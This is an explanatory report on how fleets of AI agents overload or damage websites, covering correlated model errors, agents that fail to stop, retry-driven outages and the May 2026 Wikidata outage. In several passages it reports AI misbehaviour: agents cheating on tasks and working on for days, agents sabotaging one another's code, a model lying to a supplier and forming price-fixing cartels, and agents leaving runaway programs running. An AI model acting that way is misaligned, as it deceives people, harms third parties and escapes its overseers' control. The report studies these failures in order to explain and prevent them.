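Using several models reduces the problem, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All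 nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. Kohli calculated that the nine models' votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Models may fail together partly because some questions are hard for all of them. But when Kohli adjusted for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, it explained at most about a third of the shortfall from independence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. That figure rests on only 17 problems, so a few incorrectly marked ones could change the result.

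All three studies used test questions, and a correlation between wrong answers may not be a good guide to harmful actions online. Errors by copies of a single model with the same instructions are probably at least as correlated as errors by models from rival companies.

### The race between damage and repair

Damage piles up if agents cause it faster than people can undo it. A moderator who can delete 100 unwanted pages a day can keep up with agents that create 90. If the agents create 400 a day, the backlog grows by 300 pages a day and reaches 2,100 after a week. If the agents stop then, the moderator needs another three weeks to clear it. On DseWiki, agents created roughly 400 unwanted pages a day and a moderator deleted roughly 100.

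A second moderator working at the same speed would cut the week's backlog only from 2,100 to 1,400. Stopping the agents after three and a half days would cut it to 1,050, with no extra labour.

A backlog can also make unwanted pages multiply rather than just accumulate. Suppose other agents copy from these pages, so that each page leads to 0.1 new ones for every day it stays up. If moderators remove pages after five days on average, each page leads to 0.5 new ones (R = 0.5), and each original page results in two pages in total, including itself. If moderators fall behind and removal takes 12 days, R rises to 1.2 and the number of pages keeps growing, even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

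Large fleets can avoid backlogs. When Anthropic had 80 agents build a game together for 12 hours, agents using two older models opened 876 and 980 proposals to merge their changes and left most of them unmerged. Newer models merged most of what they opened. Some did this by rarely editing one another's files, which avoids conflicts but gives up much of the benefit of working together.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

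The formula overstates the damage if p includes every mistake. Many mistakes are harmless, an agent may notice and correct some of its own, and a site's software may block others. If the 200 agents corrected half of their 2,880 bad edits and the site blocked 80% of the rest, 288 would get through.

Multiplying the error rates of two checks assumes that their errors are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how much shared errors raise the combined rate. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and its checker wrongly accepts 5%, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time when their errors overlap. At a correlation of 0.3, the rate is about 2.5%, five times the independent rate. In the paper's tests, pairing models from different families lowered the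 correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed.

Agents can also repair damage, which reduces the final harm but doesn't prevent it. In one experiment, Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. They began sabotaging each other's work. With the company's Mythos 5 model, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, across various models, the agents removed their own harmful code and asked for a human to step in. Agents using older models mostly locked one another out or never settled the conflict. Even when agents reached a truce, the damage could go on for an hour or more first.

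The formula counts harmful actions, so it doesn't suit overload, where each request may be harmless by itself. A server is overloaded when N × r, the total request rate, exceeds its capacity. The 200 agents in the example make about 3.3 requests a second if each edit takes one request, which most sites could handle. If each agent instead asked for a slot 30 times a second, as in Anthropic's queue, the total would be 6,000 requests a second.

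The four numbers also affect one another. Identical errors are easier to find and reverse than scattered ones, and people notice them sooner, which shortens T. If 1,000 agents fail in the same hour, someone will probably stop the fleet that day. Ten unrelated failures a day could go unnoticed for months, and they would total 1,000 after 100 days.

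## Why do agents keep going when they should stop?

Much of the damage a fleet does would not happen if its agents stopped once their work was finished or had become pointless. An ordinary program ends when it reaches its last instruction, but an agent without a preset limit runs until the model produces an output that ends the loop.

A model that sometimes fails to notice it should stop does little harm. Even if it recognises that its task is finished in only one round out of ten, at random, it will run for nine unnecessary rounds on average, which usually takes minutes. For an agent to run on for days, whatever keeps it from stopping has to persist through thousands of rounds.

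### Tasks that never run out

Some instructions tell an agent when to act but not when it has finished. In a small example from the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one agent kept answering the same emails because they were still in the inbox at its next check and still seemed to need a reply. Restricting the agent to unread messages helped because it then had no reason to answer emails it had already dealt with.

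An instruction to fill in missing opening hours also has a natural end, since every edit shortens the list of museums that lack them. An instruction to improve the museum entries has no natural end, because an agent can always find another sentence to rephrase. A capable model will probably find more than a weak one.

Agents can stop sensibly when they can check whether a task is finished. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent to keep looking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. It found one changed file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.

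A scheduled task can go on indefinitely even when every turn ends correctly. Suppose somebody asks a personal agent to check a rental site every half hour, finds a flat the same week and forgets about the agent. A year later, it has made about 17,500 unneeded visits. Each turn looks normal because the page loads, the agent notes any new listings and the turn ends. The site's operator can't tell these visits from ones that somebody still wants.

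The agent could ask after a month whether its owner still needs the listings, but the instruction doesn't tell it to. Shapira and colleagues' agents rarely set up scheduled jobs on their own, so most forgotten jobs probably start with a person's request. No one knows how many are already running.

### Lost records and repeated steps

Even when a task has a clear end, an agent can lose track of what it has finished. If the software drops the line marking a museum as done when it compresses the session record, the next round starts as if that museum still had to be done. Standing instructions can disappear too, as happened with Summer Yue's agent. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman in February 2026 that memory in many agents was "either nonexistent or fragile".

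In long runs, the model can process only a small fraction of the agent's history at once. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a simulation in which a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run but can take in only 69,000 at a time, about a thousandth of the total.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) classifies the failures in records of 1,642 runs from seven systems in which several agents work together on one task. Repeated steps were the most common failure, at 15.7% of the total. In another 12.4%, the agents did not recognise that the task was over, about twice the share in which they ended too early (6.2%).

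These percentages are shares of all recorded failures, and one run can contain several, so they don't mean that one run in six repeats itself. They also come from models that are now old.

Lost memory may not be the main reason agents repeat steps. Lost conversation history accounted for only 2.8% of the failures, and even if every such loss led to a repeated step, more than four fifths of the repetitions would need another cause. Agents may also repeat steps because nothing in the loop compares the work with the goal. Meiklejohn (2026) notes in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the systems with an explicit checking step had fewer failures, and that adding a check against the overall objective improved results by 15.6%.

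Newer models still repeat steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations, and repetition was again the most common failure with every model, with 86 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But with Gemini, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition is evidently a normal part of investigating, which will make harmful loops harder to detect automatically, and a server has to answer repeated requests whether they are harmful or not.

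It is unclear how far these rates apply to agents that belong to different people, because Cemri and Pan's systems had a shared workspace and a program that coordinated the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps and lost history occur only in a shared process like that, and not when each agent keeps its own record of the work. Taken literally, this is too strong for agents that run for weeks, since the agent that kept answering the same emails had its own memory files and inbox. More plausibly, such failures still occur, but an agent repeats its own work rather than another agent's.

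### Mistakes that stay in the text

A language model is trained largely to continue text in the most likely way. Late in a long session, most of the text an agent's model receives is a record of what the agent has already done. If that record contains fifty failed attempts at the same thing, another attempt is a likely continuation.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Of the first seven models tested, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time.

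The models then did much worse than this start suggested. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a model would have an even chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake. The best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, fell below an even chance within 15 steps. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on.

The decline could have happened because the text had grown too long for the models to handle well, or because the mistakes in it led to more mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the models still did worse than at the start, which must be an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

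Even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) got worse when their history contained errors, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning.

The effect of earlier errors on accuracy disappeared in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with this feature switched on were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. These models' extra training may make them more likely to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more or less afresh.

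Many agents now run on models that reason in this way, so self-conditioning in this pure form is probably much rarer than it was. Reasoning may prevent it less completely in real work than in the test, though, because a model in the test can recalculate the running total from the list of words, while an agent halfway through a wiki usually has to rely on its records of what it has done.

Some evidence comes from more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. One annotation from WebShop describes an "endless loop" in which the agent kept rewording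 its search and paging through irrelevant results. On a real shop's website, each of those searches would be a request to the server. Sinha and colleagues caution that deciding which steps in such tasks count as mistakes is partly a matter of judgement.

Telling a model to check itself did not reliably help. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous answer in every turn. Some did better at first, but the checking used up their context window and they later did worse. Others made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better. But this remedy for self-conditioning hides an agent's finished work along with its old mistakes, so the agent could repeat steps.

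According to *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, agents' measured failure rate falls over the course of a task, which seems to contradict the idea that agents get worse as they go. This could be a selection effect, in which the runs that are going badly fail early and the later figures describe only the runs that were going well. If so, the average can improve even though an agent that has started to make mistakes is getting worse.

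*Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) tested models on long chains of tasks and found that how far a model got was only partly correlated with how often it recovered from an error. GPT-5 did best on both measures, but some smaller models recovered well without getting especially far. For preventing runaways, an agent's ability to recover from errors is more useful than its ability to work for a long time.

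Research that Shapira and colleagues review suggests that recent models are less prone to simple repetition than older ones, but that reasoning models can still get stuck by reasoning in circles or by repeatedly choosing easy actions to avoid a harder one that would work.

### Agents that answer each other

Two agents can keep each other going even if each would have stopped alone, because each reply prompts another. If every message gets exactly one answer, the exchange continues indefinitely without growing. With more agents it grows. If three agents share a channel and each answers every message from the other two, one message leads to two replies, those lead to four, and the tenth round of replies alone has 1,024 messages.

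Shapira and colleagues tried to create such loops on purpose. They told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted about an hour. The agents designed a procedure for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and then switched off the scheduled jobs that had kept the conversation going.

After a request to compare notes on recent projects, Flux received its own earlier messages with its user name attached and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly described what was happening but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation.

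The idea for these tests came from a false alarm. Two agents had been writing back and forth, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages, and the exchange would have stopped without those prompts. An operator who sees only the messages can't easily tell whether the agents are keeping the exchange going by themselves.

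Sometimes an agent has no way to leave a conversation. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, under pressure from a researcher who objected to its presence. But the software started a new turn whenever somebody addressed Ash, and the model replied each time. Only an administrator could have removed it from the server. In cases like this, even a model with perfect judgement about when to stop would need a tool that let it do so.

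The two conversations between agents ended without anyone stepping in, which is mildly reassuring. An hour of chat between two agents also does little harm unless people or other agents have to read it.

### Programs that agents leave running

An agent can stop while programs it started keep running. In one test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that file for signs that it was out of date, so every check would change the file being checked. Ash wrote two small programs, one to watch the file and one to update it, started both in the background and reported that the setup was complete. Ash itself avoided the loop, but neither program had a condition for ending.

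When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the right problems, including wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the programs later. But it left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. The hour-long conversation also left behind a job that Flux had set up to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

A background program is in some ways worse than an agent that fails to stop. No model reads its results, so no model output can end the task. It can also repeat an action much faster, because it doesn't wait for a model between actions. A program that checks a page once a second makes 86,400 requests a day, 1,800 times as many as an agent that wakes every half hour. Programs of this kind caused the flood of requests in Anthropic's queue experiment. Because such a program runs separately from the agent, stopping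 the agent may not stop the requests.

Stored data can pile up in the same way. Researchers asked two agents to remember all their conversations, and each agent created a file that grew with every exchange, with no size limit. To test the limits, one researcher then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth, at a total of about 100 megabytes. The agents had not told their owner that the storage was filling up.

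### Training that rewards only success

Even an agent that notices it should stop may carry on, because its training has made giving up unlikely. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that honestly reports that it can't solve the task gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer. If it keeps trying, its expected score equals its chance of success, so even a small chance is better than giving up, as long as further attempts don't lower the score.

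If a model received a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.2 for honestly stopping, continuing would earn a higher reward on average only when the chance of success was above 20%. The reward for stopping is hard to set, because if it were too high, the model would learn to give up on tasks it could have solved.

After its incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that the lack of such an exit was one of the causes. Its agents rarely gave up on a set of very hard cybersecurity tasks, even when the tasks appeared impossible. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages they left for one another.

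If agents had discussed all tasks equally often, tasks that no model had solved before would have made up 22% of the discussion. Per task, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a previously solved one. Part of this strong association may simply be because agents on unsolved tasks had more reason to ask for help and worked longer, which gave them more time to come across the messages. OpenAI adds that the most involved agents used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

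Some agents kept working after they had the answer because they misunderstood what they needed to do to finish. They had obtained the answer by cheating, and they had read that the published version of the test also checks whether a solution uses the intended method. Many of them worked for days to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

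Agents can also keep going because they are rewarded for repeating an action. OpenAI describes a boat-racing game in which a program learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race, because its training rewarded this. An agent rewarded for each edit or message on a website would have a similar reason to continue.

OpenAI's account is persuasive about where its agents persisted but less conclusive about why, because the evidence comes from records of the runs. A proper test would compare two versions of a model, one trained with a reward for stopping and one without. Not every model persists this way. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying a cheat.

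The agents that Shapira and colleagues ran asked for instructions, but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. The researchers rate them at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, which means they can carry out well-defined parts of a task on their own. To stop safely, an agent also needs to recognise when it can't handle a task and hand it to a person, which it would do at level 3. OpenAI now plans to use graders that reward its models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

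### A simulated year in business

Long simulations show that some of these failures have become rarer. The best-known simulation is Vending-Bench, by the testing company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business. In the original version, from February 2025, every model broke down in some runs. Models misread delivery dates, forgot orders or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model reached its text limit, which is another reason to doubt that lost memory explains most loops.

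Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder second version, in which the agent manages stock, prices, daily fees and difficult suppliers for a full simulated year. Each model does five runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages each. On a leaderboard from earlier in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with an average of $7,204 and GPT-5.4 with $6,144. The top models used their tools as consistently at the end of the year as at the beginning, but they still finished far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculates a good strategy could make. The gap seems to come more from mediocre business decisions than from agents losing track of what they are doing.

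By June 2026, Andon Labs was reporting a different kind of problem, in which a model behaved badly while pursuing its goal coherently. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor. In a version of the benchmark where several models compete, it was the only one to propose fixing prices, and in Andon Labs' other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

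These results suggest that newer models are much less likely to get stuck in a loop or forget what they are doing. They can't show whether the models have become better at stopping, because the agent has good reason to keep selling until the simulated year ends, and the run ends then too. Better coherence doesn't help when a task has no end or when nobody wants it done any more. An agent that can stay on task for a year could spend that year checking a rental site for someone who has already moved into a new home.

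## How can extra requests keep a service down for days?

An agent that keeps checking a rental site for someone who has already moved does no visible harm while the site has spare capacity. But when the site is near its limit, a few extra requests can slow it down for everyone.

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second on average. Requests arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer than others, so a queue forms now and then even when the server can handle the total. In the simplest model of a queue, one server takes requests in order, and both the gaps between arrivals and the work per request vary at random. The average time between a request's arrival and its answer is then

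1/(capacity − arrivals)

With 80 arrivals a second, the average is 1/20 of a second, or 50 milliseconds. With 95 it is 200 milliseconds, and with 99 it is one second. Four more requests a second would therefore raise the average only from 50 to about 63 milliseconds when 80 are already arriving, but would make it five times as long when 95 are.

At 100 or more arrivals a second, the average wait never stabilizes because the queue keeps growing. With 120 arrivals a second, it grows by 20 every second, so after a minute 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one will take 12 seconds. Much of the software that sent them will have timed out by then. The server usually can't detect this, so it still does the work and sends answers to software that has stopped waiting.

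Real servers handle several requests at once, and some requests take far more work than others, so these exact times don't apply to them. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) measures load in units of work instead. A server that can do 100 units a second can answer 100 one-unit requests in that time, but only 50 two-unit requests. The work per request varies much more for a database that accepts free-form questions, since one question may require reading a single record and another searching through millions. A client can stay within a cap on the number of requests and still overload such a database.

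Request rates that look harmless can overload a small site. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a small database, built with the same software as Wikidata, that was receiving about a million requests a day by the end of September 2025. That is only about 12 a second, but the server, which had two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, had timeouts and needed reboots. On such a site, scrapers can follow links to an endless supply of pages that compare old versions of the same entry.

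### Retries multiply the load

Retrying makes sense when failures are rare and have nothing to do with load. If software makes up to three attempts and each fails with probability f, the average number of attempts is

1 + f + f²

If a client tries each request up to three times and 1% of attempts fail, it makes an average of 1.01 attempts per request. The server does about 1% more work, and only one request in a million fails all three times. The average rises to 1.75 when half of attempts fail and to 3 when all of them fail. Retries therefore add the most work when the server is least able to do it.

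Retries multiply further when several programs form a chain. A program that loads a page may call another that contacts the site's front server, which calls an application, which queries a database. Suppose five layers each make up to three attempts at the layer below. If every attempt fails and no layer gives up early, a fault at the bottom can turn one request into 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. Even two layers can produce nine attempts, and the people who set the number of retries in one layer often don't know how many times the other layers retry.

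An agent adds another layer of retries, because the model may call a tool again when the tool reports that a page failed to load. Three calls in total would turn 243 attempts into 729.

Software can also keep sending requests that the server has refused, and each refusal takes the server some work, though much less than an answer. In an earlier case on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public bug tracker, an engineer found that one of Wikimedia's own programs, which checks Wikidata entries for errors, had sent the query service 2.4 million requests in four hours, or about 170 a second, while the service was banning it.

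### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overload normally ends soon after its cause does, but retries can keep it going. Suppose the same server, which can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80, receives 200 a second for 30 seconds. Its users' software waits five seconds for an answer. The queue grows by 100 requests a second and reaches 3,000 by the end of the surge. Requests that arrive more than five seconds into the surge will time out.

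If nobody retries, the load falls back to 80 requests a second. The server then has spare capacity for another 20 a second, so it clears the queue in 150 seconds.

Now suppose that the software makes three attempts at each request. When the surge ends, the queue is still so long that every new request times out. Each of the 80 new requests a second leads to three attempts, so the load is 240 a second, and the queue grows by 140 a second. Users want no more than they did before the surge, but the repeated attempts keep the queue so long that their requests continue to time out.

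The server still processes 100 requests a second, which would be enough for all 80 users if the answers arrived in time. But it spends that capacity on old requests whose senders have given up. It would recover if it discarded those requests and answered recent ones first.

The danger depends on how busy the server is on an ordinary day. If every request leads to three attempts, the server can clear the queue by itself only when its normal load is below about 33, because three times that load must be below 100. Between 33 and 100, it works normally until something overloads it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls the lower range the stable state, the upper range the vulnerable state, and a self-sustaining overload a metastable failure. To recover from such a failure at a normal load of 80 without changing the software, the site in the example would have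 to turn away nearly 60% of its usual users for a while.

Huang and colleagues reproduced such failures in test systems and found that the size and duration of the surge matter too. In the example, a surge of three seconds instead of 30 would leave a queue of 300 requests. None would time out, and the server would catch up within 15 seconds.

A fall in capacity can have the same effect as a surge. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work cuts its capacity to 600, requests begin to fail, and retries raise the load to 1,400. The capacity returns to 1,000 when the background work ends, but the service stays overloaded.

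Operators could avoid the vulnerable state by leaving most of their capacity idle, but that is expensive. Many instead use a cache, a store of recent answers that a site can resend without redoing the work. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if the cache handles 90% of them. If the cache suddenly empties, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle. The cache refills only with answers from the database, which is now too busy to produce many.

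Bronson and colleagues drew their examples from failures at Facebook and didn't measure how common the pattern was. Huang and colleagues found 21 cases in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least four of the 15 major outages that Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, had over a decade. Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the cases. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted 73.5 hours.

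Load spikes helped trigger only about 35% of these failures. Engineers' mistakes and hidden software faults contributed to about 45%, and many failures had more than one trigger. In more than half, engineers had to deliberately reduce the load before the service recovered.

Those counts are a poor guide to how often ordinary websites fail in this way. Companies mostly publish reports about severe outages. The reports often lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues had to judge whether some cases qualified. The idea is older than the name. Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention to the problem but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar failures.

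Engineers can partly predict when a service is vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations and uses a simple example to show how to find the dangerous conditions. These predictions depend on assumptions about what clients do when a request fails, which are much harder to make about agents than about a program with a fixed number of retries.

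### What agents add

An agent that does one thing at a time sends fewer requests when the server is slow, because it can't choose its next action until the last one has returned a result or timed out.

Suppose 1,200 agents request a page from the server in the example at the same moment, and nobody else is using it. The server answers 500 of them in the first five seconds, and the other 700 requests time out. If each model then takes five seconds to process the failure and decide to retry, the server works through most of the old requests during the pause, and all 1,200 agents have their page within 24 seconds.

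If the software tries again immediately, 700 new requests join the queue behind the 700 old ones. The server needs seven seconds to work through the old ones, so the new ones time out as well, and so do the next 700. The server now receives 140 requests a second and works at full capacity, but it never answers one in time.

Ordinary programs that make three attempts each would give up after 15 seconds, ending the overload. Agents that keep trying can prolong it until somebody stops them. This is plausible, since some of OpenAI's agents kept working for days after they had an answer, although a model that recognises an outage may well decide to wait. Longer pauses between attempts, known as backoff, would also let the server catch up.

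On a service with many separate users, load keeps rising during an outage if clients never stop retrying. In the earlier example, a limit of three attempts per request holds the load at 240 requests a second. Without a limit, 80 new requests a second add up to 288,000 unfinished ones after an hour without answers. If clients retry each of these just once a minute, the server receives 4,800 requests a second.

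Rewording a query also adds load, because a cache can normally reuse an answer only when the same request is repeated. An agent that searches for "Graz museum opening hours" and then for "opening times of museums in Graz" wants the same information, but the site has to do the search twice. The agent in Sinha and colleagues' WebShop example kept rewording its search like this. In the cache example above, only one ordinary request in ten reaches the database, so 100 reworded queries a second burden it as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. A capable model might instead respond to a timeout by writing a simpler query, which would reduce the load.

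Much of the web relies on caches in this way. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, the foundation has five caching centres in front of two main data centres. Caches often handle requests from people, which helps the sites survive spikes in traffic during big news events. Bots also visit pages that hardly anyone reads, so their requests are more likely to reach the main data centres. An agent that reads a million different articles can therefore be harder to serve than a million people who all read the same one.

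When an agent works in parallel, waiting for a slow reply no longer holds back its other requests. An agent that sends ten queries at once can keep nine of them going while the tenth is stuck, and a supervising program may start extra agents when the work falls behind schedule. Waiting doesn't hold back background programs like those in Anthropic's queue experiment either. Copies of one model also tend to act alike, which makes a burst like that of the 1,200 agents more likely.

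No publicly recorded incident is a confirmed case of agents triggering a self-sustaining overload on someone else's site. Engineers have published more detail about the Wikidata outage of May 2026 than about any other, and it lasted nearly four days for somewhat different reasons.

### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

The Wikidata Query Service runs on its own servers, each with a copy of Wikidata's data. A program called the updater sends changes from Wikidata to these servers, normally within a short time.

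*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (Novaknown, 2026) gives the main figures from Wikimedia's official incident report. The outage lasted 94 hours and 40 minutes, from 15:10 UTC on Thursday 7 May to 13:50 UTC on Monday 11 May. At its worst, half of all requests from outside Wikimedia timed out.

The engineers also described their work, partly during the outage, in *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), on Wikimedia Phabricator. "Eqiad" is Wikimedia's data centre in Virginia. "Aggressive scrapers" had started to query the public service on Thursday, and the database began to time out for many of its users. By 17:00 UTC all the query servers in Virginia had fallen too far behind Wikidata, while those in Wikimedia's other main data centre, in Dallas, were unaffected.

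The engineers identified a group of scrapers and limited their requests. Fewer queries timed out after that, but the servers in Virginia kept falling further behind.

The cause was a safety mechanism that makes the database refuse some requests when it is under too much load. The database applied this rule to the updater as well, so the servers rejected the changes that would have brought them up to date. A commenter on another page of Wikimedia Phabricator believed that the service limited requests only inside the database, not at the edge of Wikimedia's network. If so, outside queries and internal updates went through the same limit, which would help explain why the rule affected both.

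According to Novaknown, six servers kept answering queries with data more than 20 hours old. This kind of failure is easy to miss because an answer from old data looks like any other answer. An agent that asked which museums still lacked opening hours, for example, would get back museums whose hours it had added the day before, and it might add them again. There is no report that this happened in May.

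### How the outage spread to editing

The next effect was on Wikidata itself. To protect the query service, Wikidata signals editing programs to pause when the query servers have been more than about ten minutes behind for some time. Before this rule, edits could continue at full speed while the query servers fell further behind, as an engineer explains on Wikimedia Phabricator.

The rule works well if too many edits are the problem. But the same explanation also attributes delays to the size of the edited entries and the number of outside queries. The servers reload a whole entry after every edit, however small, so changes to long entries take more work. In May, outside queries overloaded the servers and the database rejected updates. Fewer edits would have left fewer updates to catch up on, but they wouldn't have stopped the scrapers or kept the database from rejecting updates.

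The rule also affects only programs that obey it. In *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, users of Pywikibot, a common tool for running bots, describe its effects in the spring of 2026. In one record from March, the tool tried 15 times, its default, with pauses that grew from 5 to 19 seconds, and gave up in under two and a half minutes. People could still edit by hand, since Wikimedia gives them priority when its servers are busy. One bot owner complained that other editors kept asking for repairs to bots that were following the rules.

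QuickStatements 3.0, a popular tool for bulk edits, instead ignored the servers' instructions on how long to wait. Its developer explained that the servers had been telling it to wait up to six hours after a refusal, which left users' jobs stuck. In January the developer made it use its own growing pauses instead. That was understandable, since users can make 90 edits a minute and six hours is a very long wait. But it meant that bots that followed the servers' instructions more closely stopped first. One user pointed out that the tool probably didn't cause the delays, because they grew even on a day when few people were editing with it.

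### Four days of searching

On Friday morning the engineers took the main group of query servers in Virginia out of service so that the servers could catch up undisturbed, and put them back a little over an hour later, at 10:51 UTC. Users on the Pywikibot page describe a delay that fell from 51 minutes to a few seconds at about 10:00 UTC and began to grow again soon after 11:00. The times match, so the users are probably describing the same morning. The servers could catch up while they had no outside queries to answer, but fell behind again when the queries returned.

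When the delay returned, the engineers set strict limits on the clients that were querying the service most aggressively. They also knew by then that the updater was being refused. One of them had a simple fix but didn't want to install it just before a weekend without thinking through its side effects. Waiting may have prolonged the outage, but it was reasonable because hasty changes can make an overload worse. Huang and colleagues describe engineers who made one worse by making changes without understanding the failure.

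The outage continued through the weekend despite the limits. The engineers had based the limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all of Wikimedia's sites, and one scraper had not appeared in that sample. On Monday they found it in the query service's own records. After they set a rule against it, the rate of timeouts returned to normal. They then kept the slowest servers out of service until those servers caught up.

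The engineers don't say why the sample missed this scraper, but a rough calculation suggests how it could happen. Wikimedia's sites get about 25 billion page views a month, so a sample of one in 128 contains about 6.5 million page views a day. A scraper that sends one very demanding query every second would appear in the sample about 675 times a day, or roughly once for every 10,000 page views. If it used many addresses, each address would appear even less often. The database was strained by the work each request caused, which a count of requests doesn't measure.

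Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes a similar difficulty during an earlier overload of the same service. The engineers' usual tools showed no obvious culprit, so they had to search the servers' records. After the May outage, they planned to add instructions for this kind of search to their emergency procedures.

Limits meant to protect a service can also block legitimate users when they are based on incomplete information. Novaknown reports that some of Wikimedia's limits did this, and that Wikimedia later lifted them. Those users lost access while at least one of the scrapers that had caused the trouble continued until Monday.

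On the published evidence, the outage lasted so long mainly because a source of heavy queries was still active and nobody had found it. In a metastable failure, where the overload sustains itself, the service would have stayed down even after the engineers dealt with the last scraper. Instead, timeouts fell to their normal rate. The system's own reactions also spread the damage, first by refusing updates and then by slowing down edits. The accounts don't include how much of the load came from retries, so retries may have made the outage worse without being its main cause.

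### Whose requests were they?

In their accounts from May, the engineers blamed scrapers and named no company. The first mention of OpenAI came in October, when Wikimedia wrote that traffic from agents it believes OpenAI operated "may have contributed" to the outage.

Some reports made a stronger claim than the Wikimedia Foundation's statement, which, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, says only that the agents may have contributed to the disruption. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, has a cautious headline, but its text adds that, according to Wikimedia, the disruption "seemed to have been triggered" as the agents visited pages and made queries.

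OpenAI told Reuters that it was working with the Wikimedia Foundation to analyse the activity. It later told RIA Novosti that it had so far found no link to the outage. This is consistent with Wikimedia's statement, because OpenAI's agents could have been querying the service that week without sending enough requests to affect it. Novaknown notes that, as of 7 October, Wikimedia had not said whether these agents were the scraper that its engineers missed.

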